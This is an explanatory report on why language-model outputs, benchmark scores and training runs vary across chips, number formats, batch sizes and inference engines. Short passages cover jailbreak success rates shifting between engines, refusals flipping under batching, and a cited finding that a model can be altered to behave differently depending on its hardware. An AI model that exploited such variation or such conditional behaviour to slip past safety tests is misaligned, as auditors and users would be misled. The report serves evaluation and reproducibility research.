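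Thinking Machines Lab tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The researchers sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". When the researchers switched to batch-invariant kernels, which always group a request's additions the same way, all 1,000 answers were the same.

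This was one prompt on one model, so 80 in 1,000 is not a general rate. The result with the new kernels is good evidence for the diagnosis, although replacing the kernels could have removed some other source of variation as well. Cankaya's experiments make that less likely, because the variation also disappeared with ordinary kernels at a constant batch size.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), written for users of the SGLang inference engine, also names varying batch size as the largest source of the problem. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) summarises the research that Thinking Machines Lab criticised. It now attributes the changes mainly to batch size, which affects how kernels divide up the work, and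 to the number of GPUs.

### What has to match for identical output

Cankaya, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, tested which conditions make a model's output repeatable. Cankaya ran models from several developers on rented Nvidia GPUs, using unmodified versions of vLLM and of Hugging Face's Transformers library, without turning on any of the settings meant to make results repeatable. Most prompts were about 10,000 tokens long. When comparing generated answers under different conditions, Cankaya made every run continue from the same tokens, so that an early change in wording could not cause all the later differences.

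Repeated runs gave bitwise identical results when the following stayed the same:

1. the model of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format in use
3. the way the software splits the model across chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
5. the number of requests in the batch at each step

A busy server adds and removes requests while it is generating an answer, so the record needs the batch size at each step. If the server processes new prompts and generates tokens in the same pass, the record also needs the length of each request and whether the server is processing its prompt or generating its tokens. At temperatures above zero, repeating an answer also requires the same random token choices.

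Different A100 cards, rented from two cloud companies, gave identical results, so small manufacturing differences between cards did not cause the differences in output. The other requests in the batch affected the results only through their number and size, not their content.

Changing the batch size did not always change the result. It had no effect while the model was processing a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens, apparently because the library used a single kernel above that length. During generation, neighbouring batch sizes, such as four and five, sometimes gave identical results, though less often as the text grew longer. A tester who tried only a few batch sizes, or only long prompts, could easily conclude that batch size does not affect results.

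The exceptions to repeatability came from atomic additions. Cankaya ran Qwen 3 8B in a compressed integer format with two kernels. Every run was identical with one kernel, but results changed from run to run with the other, which used atomic additions. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the only mixture-of-experts model that did not repeat exactly, and Cankaya traced this to the way its kernels unpacked 4-bit weights. Kernels that use atomic additions are now rare in inference, but an auditor can't rule them out without knowing which kernels the developer uses.

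Cankaya also ranks the causes roughly by the size of the numerical difference they produce. Number format and quantization come first, followed by the attention implementation, the type of chip, and finally batch size, tensor parallelism and the remaining factors. As a baseline, Cankaya measured the difference between an A100 and an H100 running the same set-up, then changed one setting as well as the chip.

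| Setting changed as well as the chip | Difference while processing the prompt, relative to the chip change alone |
|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization method | 26.7 times |
| Attention implementation | 10.5 times |
| Batch size | 1.08 times |
| Number of chips in tensor parallelism | 0.90 times |

A value near 1 means that the extra change was lost among the differences the chip had already caused.

It is unsurprising that quantization ranks first, because it changes the model's weights. Two versions quantized differently are slightly different models, and their outputs would differ even if neither chip rounded its sums. The other causes affect only how a machine calculates with the same weights.

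Batch size comes near the bottom of this ranking, but Thinking Machines Lab calls it the main cause. These findings are compatible because they concern different comparisons. On any one server, the number format, attention kernel and chip usually stay the same while the batch size changes constantly, so batch size explains why a server answers the same prompt in different ways. When two laboratories compare results from separate machines, the causes ranked higher are more likely to explain the differences.

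"Type of chip" also covers more than the design of the matrix units. Cankaya compared seven Nvidia GPUs running the same model in FP16. The H100 and H200 gave identical results. The A100 and L40S differed by 0.450 on Cankaya's measure, not much less than the 0.526 between the A100 and H100. Yet Khattak and Mikaitis found that the tensor cores of the A100 and L40S handle 16-bit numbers in the same way. The difference between the A100 and L40S must come from other circuits, such as the ones for exponentials, or from the kernels the library selects for each chip. If two chips give different results, an auditor can't assume that the arithmetic built into the chips is the reason.

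All of Cankaya's tests used Nvidia hardware. The same principles should apply to other chips, but the ranking does not measure those made by AMD, Google or Huawei.

### From a rounding error to a different text

Most rounding errors never reach the user. At temperature zero, a tiny error can change the output only when the two highest-scoring tokens are almost level. Yuan and colleagues give an example of such a near-tie from a model running in BF16. Two runs of the same question had produced the same text up to that point.

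| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other |
|---|---|---|
| "know" | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| "have" | 43.91% | 46.65% |

The first run continued with "know" and the second with "have". A very small rounding error can shift a probability by three percentage points. A token's probability is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its score, so the first pair of probabilities implies that the two scores were about 0.125 apart. Between 16 and 32, neighbouring BF16 numbers are exactly 0.125 apart. If the scores were in that range, rounding one of them to the next BF16 number would turn a clear lead into a tie.

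The same formula shows which tokens are vulnerable. If rounding shifts one token's score by a small amount *d*, its probability *p* changes by approximately:

- change in probability = *p* × (1 − *p*) × *d*

At a probability of 50%, the change is a quarter of *d*. At 99%, it is about a hundredth.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in four models with 8 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered ten general-knowledge questions in batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the researchers compared the token probabilities up to the point where the answers diverged. Probabilities between 10% and 90% varied noticeably, while those near 0% or 100% hardly changed. The variation was similar across all four models and on both Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend 910. On this evidence, some models give less stable answers because more of their token probabilities fall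 in the middle range or because their answers are longer, not because their arithmetic is noisier.

The problem can also occur at higher temperatures. Testers often fix the sequence of random numbers that the software draws so that they can repeat a run, but a small change in a token's probability can still change which token the software picks. Suppose "know" covers the range from 0 up to its probability and the draw is 0.48. In the first of Yuan and colleagues' runs, "know" has a probability of 0.4975, so the software would pick it. In the second, its probability is 0.4664, so the software would pick another token.

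Once two runs choose different tokens, the rest of their answers can differ completely. This is a particular problem for reasoning models, which work through a question at length before answering. Their outputs contain many more tokens, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely next tokens often had very similar probabilities.

Yuan and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, on the mathematics problems in MATH500. They ran it at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which combined two types of GPU, two numbers of GPUs and three batch sizes. In BF16, over 90% of the problems produced answers that diverged somewhere among the 12 set-ups. In FP32, only 2.2% did, and the answers usually diverged much later in the text. The weights and problems were the same in both cases, so the main difference was the size of the rounding errors.

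A simple calculation illustrates the effect of length. Suppose that each token has a 0.01% chance of coming out differently on a second machine. The probability that two answers of *n* tokens diverge somewhere is then:

- probability of divergence = 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ

This gives about 5% for an answer of 500 tokens and about 63% for one of 10,000. The 0.01% is an illustrative assumption, not a measured rate, and real changes cluster where the model has two nearly equal options. In the Feynman test, all 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, and eight diverged at the next one. Those eight were no less accurate than the rest, since Queens is part of New York City.

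## How far do benchmark and safety results move with hardware and serving software?

A mathematics benchmark usually checks only the final answer, so a model can word its reasoning differently on a second machine and still get the same mark. Scores therefore change less than the model's wording does. Published score differences for nominally the same model range from a fraction of a percentage point to more than 50 points. The largest come from compressed models, software settings and faults. Rounding alone usually causes much smaller differences.

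### Changing the chips and the batch size

Yuan and colleagues used a single inference engine, vLLM, and varied the hardware and batch size. Their 12 set-ups used two or four A100 or L40S GPUs, with batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights, two of them reasoning models, each in three number formats.

Their best-known result is that the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by up to 9% at temperature zero. This figure is a standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from their average, so the gap between the best and worst set-ups was larger. In BF16, scores on the six A100 set-ups alone ranged from 36.7% to 53.3%. But the test, AIME'24, consists of only 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, so that range is the difference between 11 and 16 correct answers. The same model's scores varied much less on longer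 tests.

| Test | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 (30 problems) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 |
| MATH500 (500 problems) | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| LiveCodeBench, medium | 2.28 | 2.21 | 0.44 |
| LiveCodeBench, hard | 1.19 | 1.98 | 0.42 |

*Standard deviation of accuracy over the 12 set-ups, in percentage points.*

The two models without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME'24, even in BF16, partly because they solved so few of the problems that their scores had little room to fall.

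The type of chip does not explain most of the variation. On AIME'24 in BF16, scores varied widely even on the same chip, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points among the A100 set-ups and 11.8 among the L40S set-ups. Combined with the overall standard deviation of 9.15, this implies that the two chips' average scores were about 5 points apart, or one and a half problems. With only six scattered scores per chip, that gap could easily be due to chance. Yuan and colleagues found no clear pattern in accuracy by chip, number of chips or batch size.

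Averaging many answers removes most of the variation. The researchers also had the model answer each AIME'24 problem repeatedly at temperature 0.7, using only A100s. In BF16, the standard deviation across set-ups was 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem and 0.37 points with 64. The 64-answer runs averaged 54.4% in FP32, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.9% in BF16, so although 16-bit precision made single runs less predictable, it didn't make the model worse at mathematics.

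Sampling temperature had a larger effect. In FP32 at temperature zero, the model scored 43.3% in all six A100 set-ups, about 11 points below its average at temperature 0.7. Anyone comparing two published scores should check settings like this before attributing a difference to hardware.

### Changing the serving software

Pape and colleagues instead kept the chip fixed, an Nvidia H100, and changed the inference engine. They ran five open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters on vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, with Hugging Face's Transformers library as the reference. Every model ran in FP16 at temperature zero, and the engines handled one request at a time so that batch size could not affect the results. The four benchmarks covered school mathematics (GSM8K), science (GPQA Diamond), factual knowledge (SimpleQA Verified) and programming (LiveCodeBench).

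The largest gap was 16.6 points. On GSM8K, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.5% with Transformers and 61.9% with Ollama. Much of this gap came from two of Ollama's default settings:

- Ollama added an extra marker for the start of the text, even though the researchers had already formatted the prompts and told it to leave them alone. Removing the marker raised the score by 7.4 points.
- It applied a repetition penalty, which makes the model less likely to reuse tokens that have already appeared. This damaged the model's step-by-step reasoning, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points.

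The researchers tested these changes separately, and the two gains add up to more than the gap, so their effects must overlap. LMDeploy also added the extra marker for this model, and removing it raised the score from 73.5% to 78.2%, level with most of the other engines.

Transformers, llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM did not have these problems, and their GSM8K scores for this model were within 0.3 points of each other. A tester who saw only the 16.6-point figure would greatly overestimate the effect of rounding.

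On GPQA Diamond, though, engines without these defaults still disagreed. Qwen3 30B, a model from Alibaba, scored 45.5% with Transformers and 40.2% with vLLM, a gap of 10 or 11 questions out of 198. No engine was best for every model and test. Some of the remaining variation comes from techniques that speed up inference, such as prefix caching, which stores the computation for the start of a prompt and reuses it for later prompts that begin the same way. Switching it off raised one GPQA score by 3.5 points and lowered others slightly. LMDeploy also had a kernel that chose arbitrarily between tokens with equal scores, and correcting this lowered one model's GPQA score by 3.5 points.

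Pape and colleagues then repeated the GSM8K test on another Nvidia chip, the L40, which allows a comparison between the effect of the chip and that of the software.

| Engine | H100 | L40 |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 78.5% | 78.0% |
| llama.cpp | 78.2% | 78.2% |
| SGLang | 78.2% | 78.9% |
| vLLM | 78.3% | 78.5% |
| LMDeploy | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| Ollama | 61.9% | 61.7% |

*GSM8K accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.*

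Changing the chip moved every score by less than one point, both for this model and for Llama 3.1 8B, while changing the engine moved scores by up to 17.2 points on the L40. This is the clearest published comparison that separates the effect of the chip from that of the software, but it covers one benchmark and two chips from the same manufacturer.

Many answers can also change while the score stays stable. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model's final answers differed from the reference on 27% of the GSM8K questions, but accuracy fell by much less. Some wrong answers became right, and others changed to different wrong answers.

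In 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, the five models ranked in the same order as with Transformers. The exception was on GPQA, where Qwen3 4B led the DeepSeek model by 35.9% to 33.3% with Transformers but trailed it by 35.4% to 35.9% with LMDeploy. Rankings are therefore most likely to change when two models are only a few points apart.

Readers of research papers often can't tell which engine produced a score. Pape and colleagues collected more than 35,000 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2023 and 2025, and used a language model to pick out 9,018 that involved running open-weight text models. Three-quarters of these linked to code or a project page, but the researchers could confirm a list of the required software for only 3,860, or 43% of the 9,018. These lists don't always give exact versions. Of the 2,257 papers without a link, 820 named the engine. The other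 1,437 gave neither code nor an engine name, so nobody could reconstruct the set-up from what they published.

### Jailbreaks and refusals

Engines can affect safety results too. Pape and colleagues measured how often JailbreakBench's adversarial prompts succeeded against two of their models. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the success rate differed by 8.9 points between engines. Llama 3.1 8B consistently resisted the attacks, with a success rate of 2% on vLLM.

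It isn't clear how much of the 8.9-point gap comes from rounding. The researchers measured the effects of the extra marker and the repetition penalty on GSM8K and GPQA, but not on JailbreakBench, so correctable defaults may explain part of it. The practical conclusion about this model would also be the same on any engine, since attacks succeeded 51.8% of the time on vLLM and, given the size of the gap, more than 40% of the time on all the others.

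*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines batching alone. Kadadekar, an independent researcher, gave small models the same prompts under different batch conditions at temperature zero and checked whether the models switched between refusing and complying. The tests also included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions to check whether refusals changed more often than other answers.

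In the first experiment, on three models with 1 to 3 billion weights, an automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety results and 0.14% of the others. Kadadekar then read 63 of the changed cases and judged that only 17 were genuine and the rest were scoring errors, such as reworded refusals that the scorer had misread. No second reviewer checked these judgements, which lower the estimated rate to about 0.16% of prompts.

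A larger experiment with 15 models did not confirm that refusals are especially fragile. Safety results changed about as often as other results, and the rate for individual models ranged from zero to 2.39%. All scoring was automatic, so the rates probably include errors like those in the first experiment. A model's type of safety training did not predict its rate. How often batching changed the model's text at all was a much better predictor, and a tester can measure that easily without judging whether any answer is harmful.

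The direction of the changes is uncertain. Across the 15 models, 159 answers changed from compliance to refusal and 81 changed the other way. In a separate experiment that mixed different users' requests in one batch, 28 of the 31 changes were towards compliance. That experiment could not have detected an overall shift smaller than 4.7 points, and the researcher could confirm batch sharing in only 22% of cases.

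The evidence that batching causes such changes is stronger. Kadadekar used an H100 to rerun 55 cases that had changed earlier. Of these, 22 changed again with standard vLLM and none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

Kadadekar advises operators to test quantization before batching, because companion studies on the same systems found that quantization had much larger effects. The paper does not give their figures. The claim is plausible, since quantization alters the model's weights, but this paper is not independent evidence for it.

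### Hosted services

When someone uses an open-weight model through a hosting company, that company chooses the chip, number format and engine. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, bugs and instabilities at these providers are the biggest source of evaluation errors, particularly for newer models.

In August 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on a range of services. Scores on the 2025 AIME problems differed widely between services, and the luck of a single run can't explain the gaps because the company ran the problems 32 times on each. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, recorded the results before and after several companies made fixes.

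| Service | First median score | Median score on 20 August |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, Deepinfra, Novita, Together.ai | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% | 93.3% |
| Amazon | 83.3% | 80.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Google Vertex | not listed | 83.3% |
| CompactifAI | 36.7% | not listed |

Azure scored low because it was running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request got medium effort when the testers had asked for high. CompactifAI sells heavily compressed versions of models, which probably explains its result. Cerebras and Groq run models on chips they designed themselves, and both eventually matched the best of the other services, so in this test unusual hardware did not prevent a full score once the software was right.

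The August 2025 test compared services with one another. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since begun to compare them with a fixed reference. It runs a model's official weights on its own installation and reports each service's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy it measures there. The first three models tested were GLM-5.2, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A low percentage shows that a service differs from the reference, but further testing is needed to tell whether the cause is quantization, a custom kernel or a bug.

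Some developers now check other companies' copies of their models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes a test for services that host its Kimi models. Part of it covers tool calls, which are requests a model makes to another program and must write in an exact format. The vLLM post *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that on Moonshot's own service, 1,286 of 4,000 requests led to a tool call, all in the correct format. The same model gave very different results when it was first run on vLLM for the post.

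The developer's own service is also an imperfect standard, because a second Moonshot service made a different number of tool calls (1,301) on the same test. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* adds a test with long answers because short benchmarks can miss faults in the KV cache and damage from quantization. Moonshot has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells access to the same models as the companies it checks.

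Outsiders can't make this kind of comparison for a closed model, because they have no copy of the weights to use as a reference. The most detailed public account comes from Anthropic, which described three faults that affected Claude in August and September 2025. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, a problem unrelated to the type of chip. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

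The other two faults were on Google TPU servers. One was the compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most probable token. The second was a configuration error that occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters could appear in an answer to an English question. This error affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for about four days and Sonnet 4 for just over a week.

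Neither TPU fault affected customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service. An auditor who tested the model through one of those services would have missed both faults, while some of Anthropic's direct customers were getting corrupted answers.

The compiler bug also shows that rounding and software faults can be connected. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPUs occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to a mismatch between steps that used 16-bit numbers and steps that used 32-bit numbers, which could rank different tokens as most probable. When the engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround in August 2025, they exposed the compiler bug that the workaround had hidden.

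Anthropic ordinarily checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases. It admits that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Users began to complain in early August, but the company didn't open an investigation until late in the month. It has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve customers. It published no scores for the faulty servers, so outsiders can't tell how much the faults would have changed a benchmark result.

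### What counts as a real change

A difference between two scores can be perfectly repeatable without meaning that one set-up is better. Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 random seeds, and most gave the same score all 12 times. The seed has almost no effect at temperature zero, so the repeats show only that the computation is stable, not whether the same engine would score higher on a new set of questions.

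The usual margin of error addresses that problem. For a score *p* on *n* questions, the 95% margin is approximately:

- margin = 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The margin of error for a model that scores 85% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond is 5 points either way. It is about 2 points for a score of 78% on GSM8K's 1,319 questions, and 18 points for a score of 50% on a 30-question AIME test. A tester would need about 4,900 questions to reduce the margin to one point at 85% accuracy.

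The margin of error rises to about 7 points for the difference between two independent scores of about 85% on GPQA-sized tests. A tester who runs the same questions on two machines can measure the difference more precisely by comparing the results question by question. Most questions get the same mark both times, so only those whose marks change help show whether one set-up is better. If neither is better, each of those marks is equally likely to change in either direction.

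Suppose a model gets 169 of the 198 questions right on one machine (85.4%) and 163 on another (82.3%). This 3-point gap could arise in two ways.

| Right only on the first machine | Right only on the second | Probability of a split at least this uneven by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 3% |
| 16 | 10 | 33% |

In the first case, every answer that changed scored worse on the second machine, which is reasonable evidence that something is wrong with it. In the second, 26 answers changed in no clear direction, as one would expect from rounding. A reader who sees only the two overall scores can't distinguish these cases, so Pape and colleagues ask researchers to publish a score for each question.

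Answers at higher temperatures are partly random, so the tester should also have the model answer every question many times on both machines, average the scores for each question, and compare the averages.

The measured spread also depends on how many set-ups the tester tried. The gap between the best and worst of six engines will nearly always be larger than the gap between two engines picked in advance, even if none of them is really better. The headline spreads in these studies therefore exaggerate the effect of a typical change of engine. But a difference within the margin of error doesn't prove that two set-ups are equivalent, since a short test can miss a real fault.

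### Safety thresholds and deployment hardware

A one-point shift can matter a lot when a rule depends on a cut-off and a model scores close to it. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a test of dangerous skills. Suppose also that changing the set-up moves scores with a standard deviation of 1 point, about what Yuan and colleagues found on MATH500. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a model that averages 49.5% would reach the threshold in about 31% of set-ups. A model that averages 47% would reach it in about one in 700, and a model that averages 20% would effectively never reach it.

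The developer could therefore get a different legal or practical result by changing the machine, without intending to cheat. When a score is near the cut-off, a single run is weak evidence either way, so the tester needs more questions and more than one set-up.

At Kadadekar's corrected rate of 0.16%, batching would change about 1,600 results in a million prompts like the ones in the test. That hardly affects an average refusal rate, but it would undermine a claim that a model never answers a certain kind of request. Many of the test prompts were deliberately harmful, so the rate in everyday use could be very different. Someone who wants a harmful answer can also ask repeatedly at a higher temperature, which gives them many more chances of getting one than a change of batch size does.

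Pape and colleagues cite security research showing that someone can deliberately alter a model so that its behaviour depends on the chip or software that runs it. A good result on an auditor's machine therefore doesn't guarantee the same behaviour elsewhere. Safety tests should cover every combination of hardware, number format and engine that the developer will use in deployment.

### The largest closed models

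There is little public evidence about the most capable closed models. Yuan and colleagues tested models with up to 8 billion weights, Pape and colleagues tested models with up to 30 billion, and most of Kadadekar's models had 3 billion or fewer. Anthropic's account covers large closed models, but it describes faults without giving scores.

Epoch AI provides some indirect reassurance. It found that most of the GPQA scores developers reported for leading models released between 2023 and 2025 were close to the results of its own standardised runs. This agreement makes exaggeration less likely, but it doesn't show what would happen on a different chip, because outside testers of a closed model have to use a service that the developer or one of its partners runs.

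Results from small models are also hard to extend to larger ones. Longer reasoning gives two runs more opportunities to diverge, but a strong model may still reach the right answer in both. The largest reasoning model that Pape and colleagues tested, Qwen3 Thinking 30B, scored about 94% on GSM8K with every engine for which they report a result, and the scores differed by less than half a point. On LiveCodeBench, where the model scored about 60%, its scores differed by 5.7 points between engines. A frontier model's scores could be very stable on an old benchmark and much less stable on a difficult new one.

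A developer that serves one model on several kinds of chip could settle much of this by publishing the model's results for each question on each chip. Anthropic says it has "strict equivalence standards" for Claude across Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's hardware, but in its account of the faults it does not explain how it measures equivalence or how large a difference it accepts.

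## Can a training run be repeated on other hardware?

When a finished model answers a prompt, a rounding error can affect only that answer. During training, it changes the weights, and every later step starts from the changed weights. Whether someone can repeat a run on other hardware depends on how closely they need the results to match. They might want:

- identical weights, equal in every bit
- the same behaviour, meaning that both models perform alike on tests even if their weights differ
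- the same conclusion, such as that one training method works better than another

Developers can get identical weights by repeating a training run on matching machines, but not normally on different types of chip. Repeated runs usually give similar average scores, though the resulting models may disagree on many individual questions. In reinforcement learning, the number format can determine whether a training method works at all, so conclusions about a method may not hold if the format changes.

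### Identical weights

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained language models on machines from a cloud company. The 15 healthy machines gave exactly the same results for the same computation because the compiler fixed the order of the operations. Google's *Gemini* report (2023) describes using fully deterministic systems while developing a much larger model. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) at ByteDance fixed the random seeds, the kernels and the order in which chips exchange data, and measured no loss of speed.

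These results depend on matching hardware. A different type of chip rounds differently, so the weights may no longer match after the first update. Changing the number of chips has a similar effect, because splitting the text among eight copies of the model instead of four changes how the system groups their gradients when adding them. If each copy still processes the same amount of text per step, doubling the number of copies also doubles the text behind each update, which changes the training method.

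The number of chips can change during a large training run. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes hardware failures that interrupted training several times an hour. When a group of chips failed, training continued on the others until the group recovered. About 4.5% of the computed steps were repeats or returns to an earlier point, made while engineers investigated problems. To reproduce the exact weights, another team would need a log of these events as well as the code and data.

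Small differences in a training run can grow quickly. Ma and colleagues trained the same model on a healthy machine and on one with a hardware defect. The two sets of weights were identical for about 450 steps, until the defective machine made an error and they rapidly drifted apart. On most of the other defective machines tested, the weights drifted at similar rates, even though some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers concluded that an error's main effect is to start the drift, which the training process then amplifies. The training loss was still nearly identical on all the machines. A rounding difference between two healthy chips should be able to start the same kind of drift.

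### Similar scores, different answers

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a baseline for ordinary variation between runs by repeatedly training two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights, without introducing faults. The final losses of any two runs of the same model differed by less than 0.0005, which corresponds to a change of less than 0.05% in the typical probability of the correct token. These runs lasted fewer than 1,000 steps, so longer ones might differ more.

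Models with similar scores can still give different answers. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B twice, training it further on particular tasks. Both runs used healthy hardware and differed only in the order of the training examples.

| Test | Accuracy with one order | Accuracy with the other | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA | 90.8% | 89.5% | 6.7% |
| OpenBookQA | 83.8% | 86.3% | 18.7% |
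| MathQA | 37.2% | 38.8% | 56.8% |

Most models from the defective machines disagreed with the healthy machine's model less than a model trained with a new random seed would. An auditor who finds that two chips produced different models should therefore check whether the difference is larger than a new seed would cause.

### The same image models on four GPUs

The best evidence that training hardware can affect some groups more than others comes from image classifiers. For *On The Fairness Impacts of Hardware Selection in Machine Learning* (2024), Nelaturu, Ravichandran and colleagues trained the same networks on four Nvidia GPUs: the T4, V100, A100 and L4. They used the same random seeds, image order and software versions on each GPU, and averaged the results over about five seeds.

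Their networks classified everyday objects in CIFAR-10, faces by ethnicity in UTKFace, and faces by sex and hair colour in CelebA. For each group of images, the researchers measured how much the model's loss changed when they trained it on a different GPU, and reported the largest change.

| Dataset | Group | Largest change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ships, with as many images as other classes | 0.017 |
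| CIFAR-10 | Ships, with 80% of their images removed | 0.046 |
| UTKFace | White, the largest group | 0.034 |
| UTKFace | Others, the smallest group | 0.122 |
| CelebA | Women without blond hair, the largest group | 0.025 |
| CelebA | Blond men, the smallest group | 0.23 |

These figures are not percentage points of accuracy. The researchers also compared how much each group's accuracy varied between GPUs. The gap between the most and least affected groups was 1.91 points on the unbalanced version of CIFAR-10 and 2.34 points on CelebA.

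Their explanation starts from a limit on how much a group's loss can change. If *d* is the distance between the two models' weights, then for small *d*, approximately:

- change in loss ≤ slope × *d* + ½ × curvature × *d*²

The slope is the size of the group's gradient. When training settles at a minimum, the gradient for the whole dataset is zero, so the groups' gradients, weighted by group size, must cancel. If one group has 900 images and the other has 100, the smaller group's slope must be nine times as steep, so the same small shift in the weights can change its loss much more. Curvature also tends to be greater for groups the model finds hard to tell apart from others.

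The argument works for two groups, but the paper's extension to several groups is flawed. The extension assumes that the angle between any two groups' gradients is less than 90 degrees. Such gradients can't cancel, but the argument starts from the premise that they do. The paper's measurements are better support than its theorem. In UTKFace, for example, the slope was 0.05 for the largest group and 1.07 for the smallest.

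A more practical weakness is that the paper gives no baseline for repeated runs with the same seed on the same GPU, so some of the variation may come from operations whose results vary even on a single chip. The researchers did show that developers can reduce the variation. They cut the CIFAR-10 gap from 1.91 points to 0.77 by changing the training objective to even out how close each group's images lay to the boundary between classes.

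Nobody appears to have published an equivalent study for language models, which would pre-train the same model on several types of chip and break down its results by group or subject. The research on defective machines shows that the weights of language models diverge too, but it doesn't show whether the effects are greater for, say, rare languages.

### When two programs run the same model

In reinforcement learning, rounding differences can cause a mismatch within a single training run. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually use one program, such as vLLM, to generate the answers quickly and another to compute the updates. Both use the same weights, but they round differently and so give the same tokens slightly different probabilities. This biases the updates, because the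 answers effectively came from a slightly different model than the one being trained.

Long answers make this worse, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose the programs' probabilities differ by 0.1% on each of 10,000 tokens. If the errors are random and mostly cancel, the probabilities of the whole answer differ by about 10%. If the errors are all in the same direction, they differ by a factor of about 22,000. In mixture-of-experts models, a tiny difference can also send a token to a different expert.

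The usual remedy is to weight each token or answer according to how much the two programs disagree about it. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* that this adds about 25% to the computation needed for training. They propose switching both programs from BF16 to FP16 instead. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 is eight times as precise. However, it can't store numbers above about 65,500, while BF16 goes up to about 3.4 × 10³⁸. With FP16, the mismatch between the two programs over whole answers was about 24 times smaller.

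The researchers tested the effect on training in two frameworks, using 1,460 mathematics problems that a small reasoning model solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should bring the model close to 100% on these problems.

| Format and method | Best accuracy on the training problems | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, no correction | 73% and 84% | Collapsed |
| BF16, correction for each token | 82% and 88% | Collapsed |
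| BF16, correction for each answer | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | 99% | Stable |

*Where there are two figures, they come from the two frameworks.*

Before this training, the model had scored about the same in FP16 and BF16, so FP16 did not simply make it better at mathematics. The number format also changed the scientific conclusion, because the choice of method seemed to matter a great deal in BF16 but the methods performed almost equally well in FP16. A team that repeated the comparison in the other format could therefore report a different finding in good faith.

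The experiments on these 1,460 problems all used A100s, so they show the effect of software and number format, not of changing the chip. But the chip limits which formats are available. Nvidia GPUs from before the A100's generation don't support BF16. FP16 also helped in tests on larger models, including a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion weights, though Qi and colleagues warn that FP16's narrow range could cause trouble in extremely large models.

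### Chips that make silent errors

Sometimes a faulty chip produces a wrong result without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a team from Tsinghua University and ByteDance describes software that checks for such errors while slowing training by only 0.86%. The team found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU hours and traced them to 13 faulty GPUs.

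*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes 54 days of training Meta's Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, or about 21 million GPU hours. Ma and colleagues report that this was only part of the pre-training, and that Meta attributed six interruptions in that period to silent data corruption.

| Developer | What it reported | Approximate rate |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 18 incidents in 35 million GPU hours | One per 1.9 million GPU hours |
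| Meta, Llama 3 405B | 6 interruptions in 54 days | One per 3.5 million GPU hours |
| Google, Gemini | An estimate for its largest runs | One every week or two |
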